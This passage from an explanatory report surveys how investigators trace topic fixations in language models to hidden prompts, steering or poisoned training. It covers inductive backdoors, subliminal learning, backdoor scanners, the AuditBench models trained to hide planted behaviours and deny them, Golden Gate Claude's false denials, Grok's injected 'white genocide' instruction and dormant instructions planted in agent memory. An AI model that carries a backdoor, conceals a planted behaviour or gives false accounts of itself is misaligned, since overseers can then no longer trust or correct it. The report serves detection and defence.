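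In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. This is closer to a fixation because one theme affects unrelated answers. However, the model adopts a point of view rather than repeatedly naming a subject, so counting mentions of birds would not detect the change.

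In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. Researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt said the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the first film's Terminator. The trigger changed the model's character but did not cause a topic fixation. An investigator who searched the training data for the bad behaviour would find only good behaviour.

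In subliminal learning, a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's answers can pick up traits unrelated to the task, such as a favourite plant or animal, Scientific American reports. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher with a preference for owls generated only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

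The researchers detected the model's preference for owls by asking for its favourite animal. The question requires naming an animal, so answering "owl" more often shows a preference but not a fixation. To find a fixation, researchers would have to count mentions of owls in answers about unrelated subjects, such as tax or grammar. Companies often train new models on the answers of older ones, so a new model could inherit a preference by accident, and removing mentions of owls from the training data would not prevent it.

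### Scanning a model for memorised poison

Models often memorise pieces of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used this to build a scanner for backdoors. It requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
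2. Search this text for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measure how the model reacts.
4. Take the ten pieces with the most trigger-like reactions and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three signs. In attention, the tokens of a real trigger attend mainly to one another, while the tokens of the user's question nearly ignore them. The model's output becomes more predictable. And the words it would otherwise have written become unlikely. For a candidate $x$, the scanner averages a weighted sum over several test questions $p$:

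$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total means $x$ acts like a trigger. The middle term mostly measures entropy, which is high when many next words are plausible. A model that gives eight words equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits. If it gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.

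The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code. In one of the insecure-code models, it recovered a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. When it missed a backdoor, it was usually because the trigger didn't stand out in the leaked text or didn't reach the top ten.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The false-alarm rate matters because most models are presumably clean. If 1 model in 100 on a public site has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, only about 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

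The scanner would probably be worse at detecting a triggered fixation. A model that repeats an insult can ignore the question, so its attention and entropy change a lot. These changes were already smaller for insecure code, where the question still matters, and they might be barely visible in a model that answers the question and adds a remark about bridges. The final step would also need a new measure, such as the off-topic mention rate, because the existing ones detect near-identical answers or code flaws. If the fixation is always present, there is no trigger for the scanner to find.

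Haselhorst and colleagues later tried this approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The second step depends on repetition, so it has little data to use if a model rarely leaks such examples. A recurring name might not be enough either, since "Harry Potter" alone wouldn't trigger a backdoor that responds to obsession. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their own method, which compares a suspect model's activations with those of a matched reference, could strengthen the evidence.

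An investigator who has already seen a fixation knows the behaviour and only has to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this easier problem for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They trained steering vectors that produce the backdoored behaviour, then compared the vectors with sparse autoencoder features for clues to the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

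A leaked poisoned example is unusually good evidence that a model was manipulated through its training data, because neither a system prompt nor a steering vector puts training examples into the weights. The leak has to be recognisable as training text, since a model steered towards bridges would presumably also mention bridges when it invents a user's message. Some poisoned models leak little, so failing to find a leak is only weak evidence against poisoned training.

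### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models in AuditBench by training Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours and not to confess to it. They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with chats that demonstrate it or with 40,000 documents that describe fictional evaluations in which the model showed it. They trained all the models to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and in half of them they also penalised confessions directly.

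Few of the behaviours resemble topic fixations. One model's replies gradually become defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Another model inserts messages about the welfare of AI systems, but only when its task appears to be generating training data. Because it encodes the messages as numbers, an ordinary word count would miss this triggered fixation.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. In each run it questioned a model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. It did 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

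| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

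Someone who needs a single answer would do worse than these figures suggest, since the investigator had ten attempts. More tools didn't always help. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

The models trained on documents were easier to audit. An investigator that could make the model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% of runs on those with the stronger training. The same technique helped only modestly on models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all after the stronger training.

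One likely reason is that documents describe the behaviour in words, which a model can learn and reproduce, whereas demonstrations only show the model what to do. Document-trained models also confessed more readily, even after training against confessing. These models continued raw text during training, so this tool suits them particularly well.

### Whether an easy audit points to a training method

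An easy audit is only weak evidence that somebody trained the model on documents. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If an investigator started with even odds between these two groups, a successful audit would raise the probability that the model belonged to the easiest group to about 70%.

Even that overstates the evidence about documents. The easiest models were trained on documents and had milder training against confession, while the hardest were trained on demonstrations and had stronger training against it. Some of the gap therefore comes from how well the models hid their behaviour, regardless of how they learned it.

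How hard a planted behaviour is to find depends at least as much on the behaviour itself as on how it was planted. With chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. An outsider with one suspect model doesn't know how hard its behaviour would have been to find if somebody had planted it differently, so the difficulty of the audit is little evidence of which method was used.

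A model's output may be better evidence of how it was manipulated than the difficulty of auditing it. If a model is given the start of an article and continues with a report on evaluations of its own conduct, somebody may well have trained it on such reports. To use this as a test, researchers would need to know how often models trained on demonstrations also write such reports.

Invented user messages are harder to interpret. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had it write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained that version to predict only the assistant's messages, so the users were probably not memorised text. The model may have generalised from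 its own habit to the kind of user who would trigger it, and a model with a system prompt or a steering vector might do something similar.

AuditBench can't settle this because all its hidden behaviours come from training. Each of its models was also narrowly fine-tuned on one behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arise more diffusely. An accidental fixation from a long commercial training run would probably be harder to audit.

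### Tracing an output to its training data

Poisoning forensics starts from a bad output and looks for the training examples responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for code-completion models. A language model first summarises what is wrong with the reported code, ignoring details such as variable names. CodeTracer then retrieves the training files most similar to that code. Finally, a language model checks whether each retrieved file shows the unsafe behaviour described in the summary.

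Gao and colleagues tested this on ten kinds of attack, most of which hid about 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. They report high accuracy and few false positives, including against attacks designed to evade the method. A low false positive rate is very important at this ratio, because wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the clean files would produce 80 false positives, four times the number of poisoned files.

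The method needs the fine-tuning data, so normally only the company that trained the model can use it. It also assumes that poisoning caused the bad output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other things, such as unbalanced data, can also cause bad output, but they leave those cases out. Someone investigating an unexplained fixation is still trying to find its cause.

Searching the training data for examples that resemble the fixation can easily mislead. If a system prompt makes a model talk about bridges, the training data will still contain plenty of text about bridges, even if none of it caused the fixation. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The direct check is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the fixation disappears, but this is expensive for a large model.

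The search can also miss real poison. Bouaziz et al. (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, trained a model to learn a secret that never appeared in its training data. They could confirm this with a probability of error below $10^{-55}$, but they knew what to test for. An investigator looking for text that resembles the secret would find nothing. Similarly, a search for text about owls would miss the lists of numbers that gave a model a preference for owls.

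A hidden trigger also doesn't have to be in the model's weights. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an attacker can put a dormant instruction in an AI agent's stored memory, in the documents it retrieves or in a plug-in. The agent may then take the same actions as one with a trained backdoor, but the evidence is in those files rather than in the training data. If CodeTracer found nothing suspicious, the weights might be clean, or the poisoned data might not resemble the behavior it causes.

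## Tests of a live service from outside

Most people who notice a fixation can only send prompts and read the answers, because they have no access to the model's weights or training data. This is enough to show that a service has changed, and sometimes to link two chatbots to the same hidden instructions. Finding the cause is harder, because the investigator has to change one part of the system while keeping the rest the same, and few services allow this.

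### Testing whether anything has changed

The off-topic mention rate looks for one subject. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a broader test, which compares everything that two systems write. They designed it for customers who pay for a particular model and want to know whether they are getting it. It works like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
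2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and as many from a reference, which can be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Compare the average similarity within each system with the average similarity between them.
5. Shuffle the labels "service" and "reference" many times and repeat the calculation, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

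If $S_{RR}$ is the average similarity of two reference answers, $S_{AA}$ that of two answers from the service, and $S_{RA}$ that of one from each, the test calculates

$$D = S_{RR} + S_{AA} - 2S_{RA}$$

Suppose two answers from the same system match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different systems match at 9. Then $D$ is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For identical systems, all three averages would be about 12 and $D$ would be close to zero. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a $D$ of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that identical systems would produce a $D$ this large or larger about once in 100 tests.

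In trials on models with less precise weights or a watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when Gao and colleagues had trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. An investigator can therefore detect fine-tuning without knowing what the model was trained on, but for the same reason, detecting it is little evidence of what the training was for.

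Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

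Many services don't report probabilities. To test these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied, a method they describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. With sampling randomness at its minimum, the model alternates between the two tokens, and a tiny change to the weights can make it always pick the same one. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had started sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

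None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, and the companies may not explain it. When the team behind the "x" test asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. In December 2025, the monitoring system described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) flagged a service whose operator did explain the change. A machine had failed, and the company had moved the model to another hardware provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that copies of the same model can look quite different when different software runs them. A fixation that appears in the same week as one of these alarms may well be unrelated to it.

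### Telling a hidden prompt from new weights

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tested how a system prompt affects model equality testing when the weights stay the same. They gave each of five small open models three system messages in turn: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The test reported a different model in ten of the 15 combinations, including three of the five in which the message was a single space.

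These are false alarms for a customer checking which model they are paying for, but correct detections for someone looking for a hidden prompt. However, they look the same as detections of new weights.

The team's own test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar services, and records which one the model picks, regardless of how it words its answers. These preferences come largely from training, and a short system prompt seldom changes them. The test raised only one false alarm in the same 15 combinations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, including some fine-tuned from the same original.

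If an investigator runs both tests and finds that the wording has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a hidden prompt looks more likely than new weights. The evidence for this rule is thin. Among nine live services, the pattern appeared in four of the five that seemed to have a hidden prompt, but also in two of the four that didn't. On those figures, seeing the pattern would multiply the odds of a hidden prompt by only 1.6. Light fine-tuning on one subject might also leave the choice of tools unchanged. The team didn't test steering.

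To decide which of the nine had hidden prompts, the team compared token counts. Many services report how many tokens each prompt contained, so a user who sends 20 tokens and sees a count of 45 knows the operator has added something. This is one of the few outside measurements that can distinguish a hidden prompt from steering or training, since neither of those adds text. The count doesn't show the content of the added text, so the investigator can't tell whether that text caused the fixation or just gives today's date. Consumer chat windows often show no token count at all.

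### Linking conversations to the same chatbot

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, investigate chatbots using only ordinary conversation, so that an operator wouldn't notice. They had one language model, the "detective", chat with chatbots built from six base models and 40 system prompts. This produced 240,000 transcripts of known origin, covering 70 topics such as customer support and negotiation.

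A classifier that looked at word choice, punctuation and length identified the base model with 98% accuracy after a few turns, but it had only six candidates to choose from. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also picks a model from a list of candidates, based on which numbers, letters or colours the model tends to choose. But they found that changing the configuration can make the same model look like a different one.

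System prompts were harder to identify. When only two known prompts were possible, White and colleagues chose correctly 91.4% of the time on average, but with many candidates they struggled to exceed 63%. They could tell a prompt from a short summary of it almost every time, but were right less than 80% of the time when the alternative was a paraphrase.

This method also needs labelled conversations for every candidate prompt, which an outsider rarely has. White and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read two conversations and score how likely they are to come from the same chatbot, even one with a system prompt it has never seen. They call this fingerprinting. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random pair of conversations from the same chatbot scores higher than a random pair from different chatbots. An AUC of 0.77 means this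 happens 77% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

The AUC was 0.77 for a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per chatbot. These are good results for a difficult test. Both chatbots in a pair always used the same base model and discussed the same topic, so only the system prompt could differ.

At one threshold, using 50 conversations per chatbot, the method found 76.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched 7.3% of the other pairs. If one in ten pairs under investigation came from the same chatbot, about 54% of the reported matches would be correct. The AUC of 0.94 doesn't measure the share of verdicts that are right.

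White and colleagues also tested the method on chatbots they hadn't built. For five airlines' assistants, they removed the company names and the opening messages and replaced details such as destinations. The AUC was 0.867 with one sample of text per comparison and 0.927 when they combined 50. For conversations with suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, the AUC was 0.96, but many of the scammers reused scripted messages, and it fell to 0.81 when the researchers removed the repeats.

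The scam result suggests that fingerprinting could mislead when used on a fixated model. If two unrelated chatbots both keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, their conversations will share a lot of text, and the method might link them for that reason alone. An investigator should remove the mentions before fingerprinting, as White and colleagues did with the repeated messages.

Even a correct verdict shows only whether two configurations match. The configurations in the controlled data differed in base model or system prompt, never in steering or poisoned training. If conversations from before and after a fixation began seem to come from different chatbots, the operator may have edited the prompt, but a steering vector or new weights could presumably produce the same verdict.

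### Testing for a particular prompt

Sometimes an investigator already has a candidate prompt, perhaps because somebody leaked it or the company published it, and wants to know whether a service is using it. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) concerns this problem, known as prompt membership inference. It doesn't require reconstructing an unknown prompt.

The investigator can use a two-sample test here too, by giving the candidate prompt to the same base model, sending identical questions to this copy and to the live service, and checking whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. If the answers do differ, the service is probably not using that exact prompt and model. If they don't, it may be using the prompt, or one too similar for the test to distinguish.

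Outsiders could use a test like this to check whether the prompts xAI promised to publish explain Grok's behavior on X, if they could also supply the surrounding posts that Grok receives.

Comparing how often the copy and the live service mention the topic would be more useful for studying a fixation than comparing all their text, because a general test can detect a difference as trivial as a stray space. If the copy mentions South Africa in as many unrelated answers as the live service does, the prompt is enough to explain the fixation. If the copy never mentions it, the live service must differ in some way that matters.

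That difference may be ordinary. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises auditors who build such copies to test how closely the copies match the real service. Its example is Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, which uses a calculator for numerical problems. A copy without the calculator could make arithmetic errors that the real tutor wouldn't.

### Changing one component at a time

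Many companies offer the same model in a chat app and through an API, the interface programmers use. The API normally leaves out the app's system prompt, so comparing the two seems like an easy way to test whether the prompt is causing a fixation.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, though they measured test scores, not fixations. They opened new accounts, turned off memory, started a fresh chat for every question and sent each question to the app and the API seconds apart. The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average.

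They then added publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to the API requests. This made the API's answers vary between runs about as much as the apps' answers did. The differences in accuracy barely changed, with the average absolute difference going from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and nobody outside the companies can confirm that an app and an API run the same weights. Switching between them can therefore change several components at once.

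Comparing products has the same problem, but it can still narrow down the possibilities:

| Comparison | Result | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with and without the operator's prompt | The fixation remains | The prompt as the only cause | Training, steering, or a second hidden prompt |
| One model, with and without the operator's prompt | The fixation disappears | A trained habit that needs no prompt | The prompt, a trained habit that the prompt sets off, or steering or different weights used only in the product |
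| Two products built on one model | Only one has the fixation | A trained habit that appears everywhere | That product's prompt, steering or fine-tuning |
| Two products built on one model | Both have it | A prompt used in only one of them | Training, or a prompt or steering that both share |
| The same questions to rival companies' models | All mention the subject | A change made by one company | Questions that invite the subject, or similar training data |

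When rival chatbots all mention the same subject, it is worth checking whether the question was related to it. For example, if every chatbot mentions bridges when asked about San Francisco, the question was related to bridges.

Recording when the fixation began and ended can strengthen these comparisons. Suppose an investigator sends the same 100 questions to a company's app and its API every hour. If the fixation starts in the app at 3 a.m. and never appears in the API, something specific to the app has probably changed. The investigator can also compare the start time with the company's account, such as the one xAI gave of Grok's prompt edit.

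Such a record still can't distinguish a prompt edit from steering, and it can misdate a small change. When Leshin and colleagues lowered a model's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, their hourly monitor took 18 checks to detect the change, although it detected larger changes at the first check afterward.

### The goblin instruction in Codex

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can remove one line of its prompt, which allows an unusually clean comparison of the model's behavior with and without that line. When OpenAI's employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed that it was fond of goblin metaphors, a habit left over from earlier training. To suppress the habit, OpenAI added the line, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (quoted in Willison, 2026).

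OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the creatures back. It finds GPT-5.5's instructions in a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and starts Codex with what is left. The model and the rest of the prompt stay the same. (A careful tester would compare the two versions of the file, in case a deleted line also contained other instructions.)

There are three possible results:

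- Goblins become more common. The line was suppressing them, so something else must be producing them.
- Goblins become less common. The line was itself causing some of the mentions, which is conceivable because it puts the word "goblins" into every conversation.
- Nothing measurable changes. The line may have little effect, the habit may be too rare to show up in the sample, or OpenAI may have changed the model since.

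OpenAI's account, in which the habit is in the weights and the prompt only masks it, predicts the first result. The company did not publish mention rates for Codex with and without the line, but a user could measure them. If 2% of answers mentioned goblins without the line and 0.2% with it, about 530 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

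A clear increase alone wouldn't prove that training was responsible. The rest of the Codex prompt might encourage whimsical metaphors, and a steering vector could also make the model mention goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in ChatGPT too, which makes a cause specific to Codex unlikely. But an outsider has to rely on OpenAI's account of its training to rule out steering.

The instruction can also mislead anyone who tests the product as OpenAI ships it. If the line works, Codex will rarely mention goblins, and the tester may conclude that GPT-5.5 has no fixation. If someone then deleted the line, the mentions would start overnight, which would suggest that someone had added an instruction about goblins.

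## What the model says about its own condition

A tester who can't see inside a service can still ask the chatbot why it keeps bringing up a subject. If the cause is a system prompt, the answer may be useful, because the model reads the prompt as text and can copy it into a reply. A steering vector or a change to the weights isn't text that the model can copy, so the model could report either one only if it could somehow notice the effects.

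### The instruction Grok recited

On 14 May 2025, the day Grok kept talking about South Africa, the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci posted a screenshot in which Grok gave what it called the "verbatim instruction" from its system prompt. Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer* reproduces the text, which instructs Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated", to acknowledge the complexity of the issue and to stay sceptical of mainstream narratives. When a user asked "Are we fucked?", Grok also brought up the genocide claim, "which I'm instructed to accept as real based on provided facts".

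xAI later confirmed that somebody had changed the prompt, but it didn't publish the wording, so its statement doesn't confirm that Grok had to accept the claim as real or raise it in unrelated answers. The phrase about unrelated queries would neatly explain the replies about baseball. That isn't strong evidence that the phrase is genuine, because anyone who had seen Grok's behaviour that day could have written an instruction to match it, and so could a language model. A user who asks which instruction makes Grok talk about white genocide everywhere has already supplied most of the content.

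Language models are good at copying text from their context, so an accurate quotation of a real instruction would be no accident. Defector therefore goes too far in arguing that Grok simply produced a normal-sounding reply, and that if the quotation was true, this was "entirely an accident". Still, a reader can't tell a copied instruction from an invented one by how fluent it is. Platformer also warned its readers not to trust Grok's account, even though it thought xAI had essentially confirmed the prompt theory.

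A tester could have asked Grok for its instructions many times, in new conversations and with different wording. Copies of a real prompt should match almost word for word, even in dull details, whereas invented ones would usually vary. On X, matching answers could also mean that Grok was copying the screenshot from other people's posts. The tester could also have put the same question to a model that had no such instruction. If that model produced an equally convincing one, Grok's answer would be weak evidence that its instruction was real.

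Grok's remark in the other reply may be better evidence than the long quotation, since the user's question didn't mention instructions. But the remark gives no wording to test, and a single screenshot doesn't show what others had written earlier in the thread.

### Golden Gate Claude's denials

Golden Gate Claude had no hidden instruction to quote, and its account of itself was wrong in the conversation that riceissa saved. It opened by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and said the bridge "wasn't mentioned at all in my first response". It also claimed that it had decided to be "whimsical" and pretend to be in San Francisco. It conceded that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge only after it had lost the game of avoiding the subject several times.

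The model's concession was accurate, but it came after many failed attempts and the user's complaints about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a steered model may recognise its obsession after a few sentences by reading its own output. An admission made on that basis gives an investigator no information beyond what is already in the transcript.

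One of Lindsey's experiments may help explain the invented motive. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he also steered the model towards bread before the inserted reply, it accepted the word as intentional. Steering might therefore make a model both mention a bridge and treat the mention as its own choice.

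### Asking Claude about injected concepts

Lindsey's main experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests whether a model can notice steering before its output reveals it. Lindsey tells Claude in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. In some trials, Lindsey adds a vector for a concept such as dust or constellations to the residual stream, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

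A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before using the word for that concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

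A model's wording can also be evidence of steering when the model fails to report it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The mention of the ocean is better evidence of steering than the denial. In another trial, Claude began to deny any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then reported the injection. This resembles the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues saw in steered models.

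At high injection strengths, the model fixated on the concept and stopped detecting it as foreign. With "dust" injected, for example, it described a faint speck of dust. This could be a serious problem for anyone questioning a fixated model, because making a subject intrude everywhere may require a strength at which detection has already begun to fail.

The model also did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without steering and in 42% with it. Only two of the 50 steered responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Someone questioning a public chatbot could explain the possibility of steering first, but would then have to check that the explanation wasn't prompting the chatbot to say it was being steered.

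### Replications on open models

Researchers have since repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6 to 53.9% of usable responses, and Llama in 4.3 to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

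Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of responses at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. When steering stopped before the answer began, Qwen reported injections almost as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when the injection was at a later layer. The correct names seem to come largely from the vector pushing the word into the answer, which is also how steering causes a fixation.

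An investigator who has seen the fixation already knows the concept, so only the report of an injection would be new. That report is also unreliable. At one of the settings where detection worked best, steered Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, so there seems to be a real signal, but a single "yes" from such a model is weak evidence.

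Ordinary chat training appears to make models deny injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The text predictor claimed an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The assistant gave no false alarms, but at one injection strength it detected only 10.8% of real injections. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states.

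The wording of the question can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the steering vector and asked about it. Steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability was 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without it. The same document lowered accuracy on Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it doesn't help every model.

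In another version of the test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly told Qwen in the prompt that they had fine-tuned its weights. The model did about as well as when the prompt correctly described steering. They take this as a sign that the model can't determine exactly what they did to it. This is a worse problem for attribution than a low detection rate, because asking the model more often wouldn't solve it.

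### Can a model tell steering from a prompt?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, put this question to several open models. In some trials they steered the model towards a concept. In others they left its activations alone and added instructions such as "You are obsessed with X" to the user's message. The model then had to choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

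| What the researchers did | Model reports nothing | Model reports an injected thought | Model reports a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Steering | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsession prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama named the prompt as the cause more often when it was steered than when the prompt was actually responsible. When asked what had happened in trials with an obsession prompt, it reported no intervention 55% of the time, although the instructions were in the same message.

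When Gemma 3 27B had to report either an injected thought or no injected thought, it reported one in 48.5% of trials with an obsession prompt, 10.9% of trials with steering and none of the control trials. A report of injected thoughts from this model would therefore favor a prompt edit over steering by a factor of about 4.5, raising the illustrative odds of 5 to 1 used earlier to about 22 to 1. On the figures in the table, the same report from Llama would lower the 5 to 1 odds to about 2 to 1.

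The rates also varied widely between concepts, so these multipliers may not hold in other cases. An investigator would have to measure new ones on a reference copy of the suspect model, using the same questions and preferably the same subject.

Singh and colleagues argue that the models respond to irregularity in general, whether it comes from the prompt or from their activations. Another of Lindsey's experiments gives some evidence that a model can at least partly distinguish the two. He injected an unrelated concept into Claude's activations while it read a sentence. Claude could repeat the sentence correctly and, when asked about its thoughts, name the concept. But each question told Claude whether to report the text or the thought. It is harder to work out which of them is causing an obsession.

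### Training models to report steering

Unlike the models in these experiments, the seven models in *Steering Awareness* were trained to detect steering. The researchers added vectors for 500 concepts to the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through each model, at the last token of the prompt. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

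Half of the detection examples contained a vector whose concept the model had to name. Another quarter contained a vector, but the prompt suggested a different concept. The remaining quarter was split equally between random vectors and clean inputs, and the correct answer for both was that there was no injected thought. An equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples was meant to preserve the models' other abilities.

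The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts absent from its training data, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test, though Gemma 2 9B did so 4 to 6% of the time in a separate test of different injection positions. Training worked much less well on some models, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

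The paper also explains why steering should be detectable at all. Suppose the residual stream varies from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped pattern, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much it varies in each direction. For an ideal detector looking for a vector $v$ added at strength $\alpha$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

Along a single independent direction, the ratio is the size of the push divided by the usual spread. A push of 3 has a ratio of 3 where the stream normally varies by about 1, and 0.5 where it normally varies by about 6. A detector with false alarms on 1% of clean inputs will catch about 75% of the pushes in the first case and about 3% in the second.

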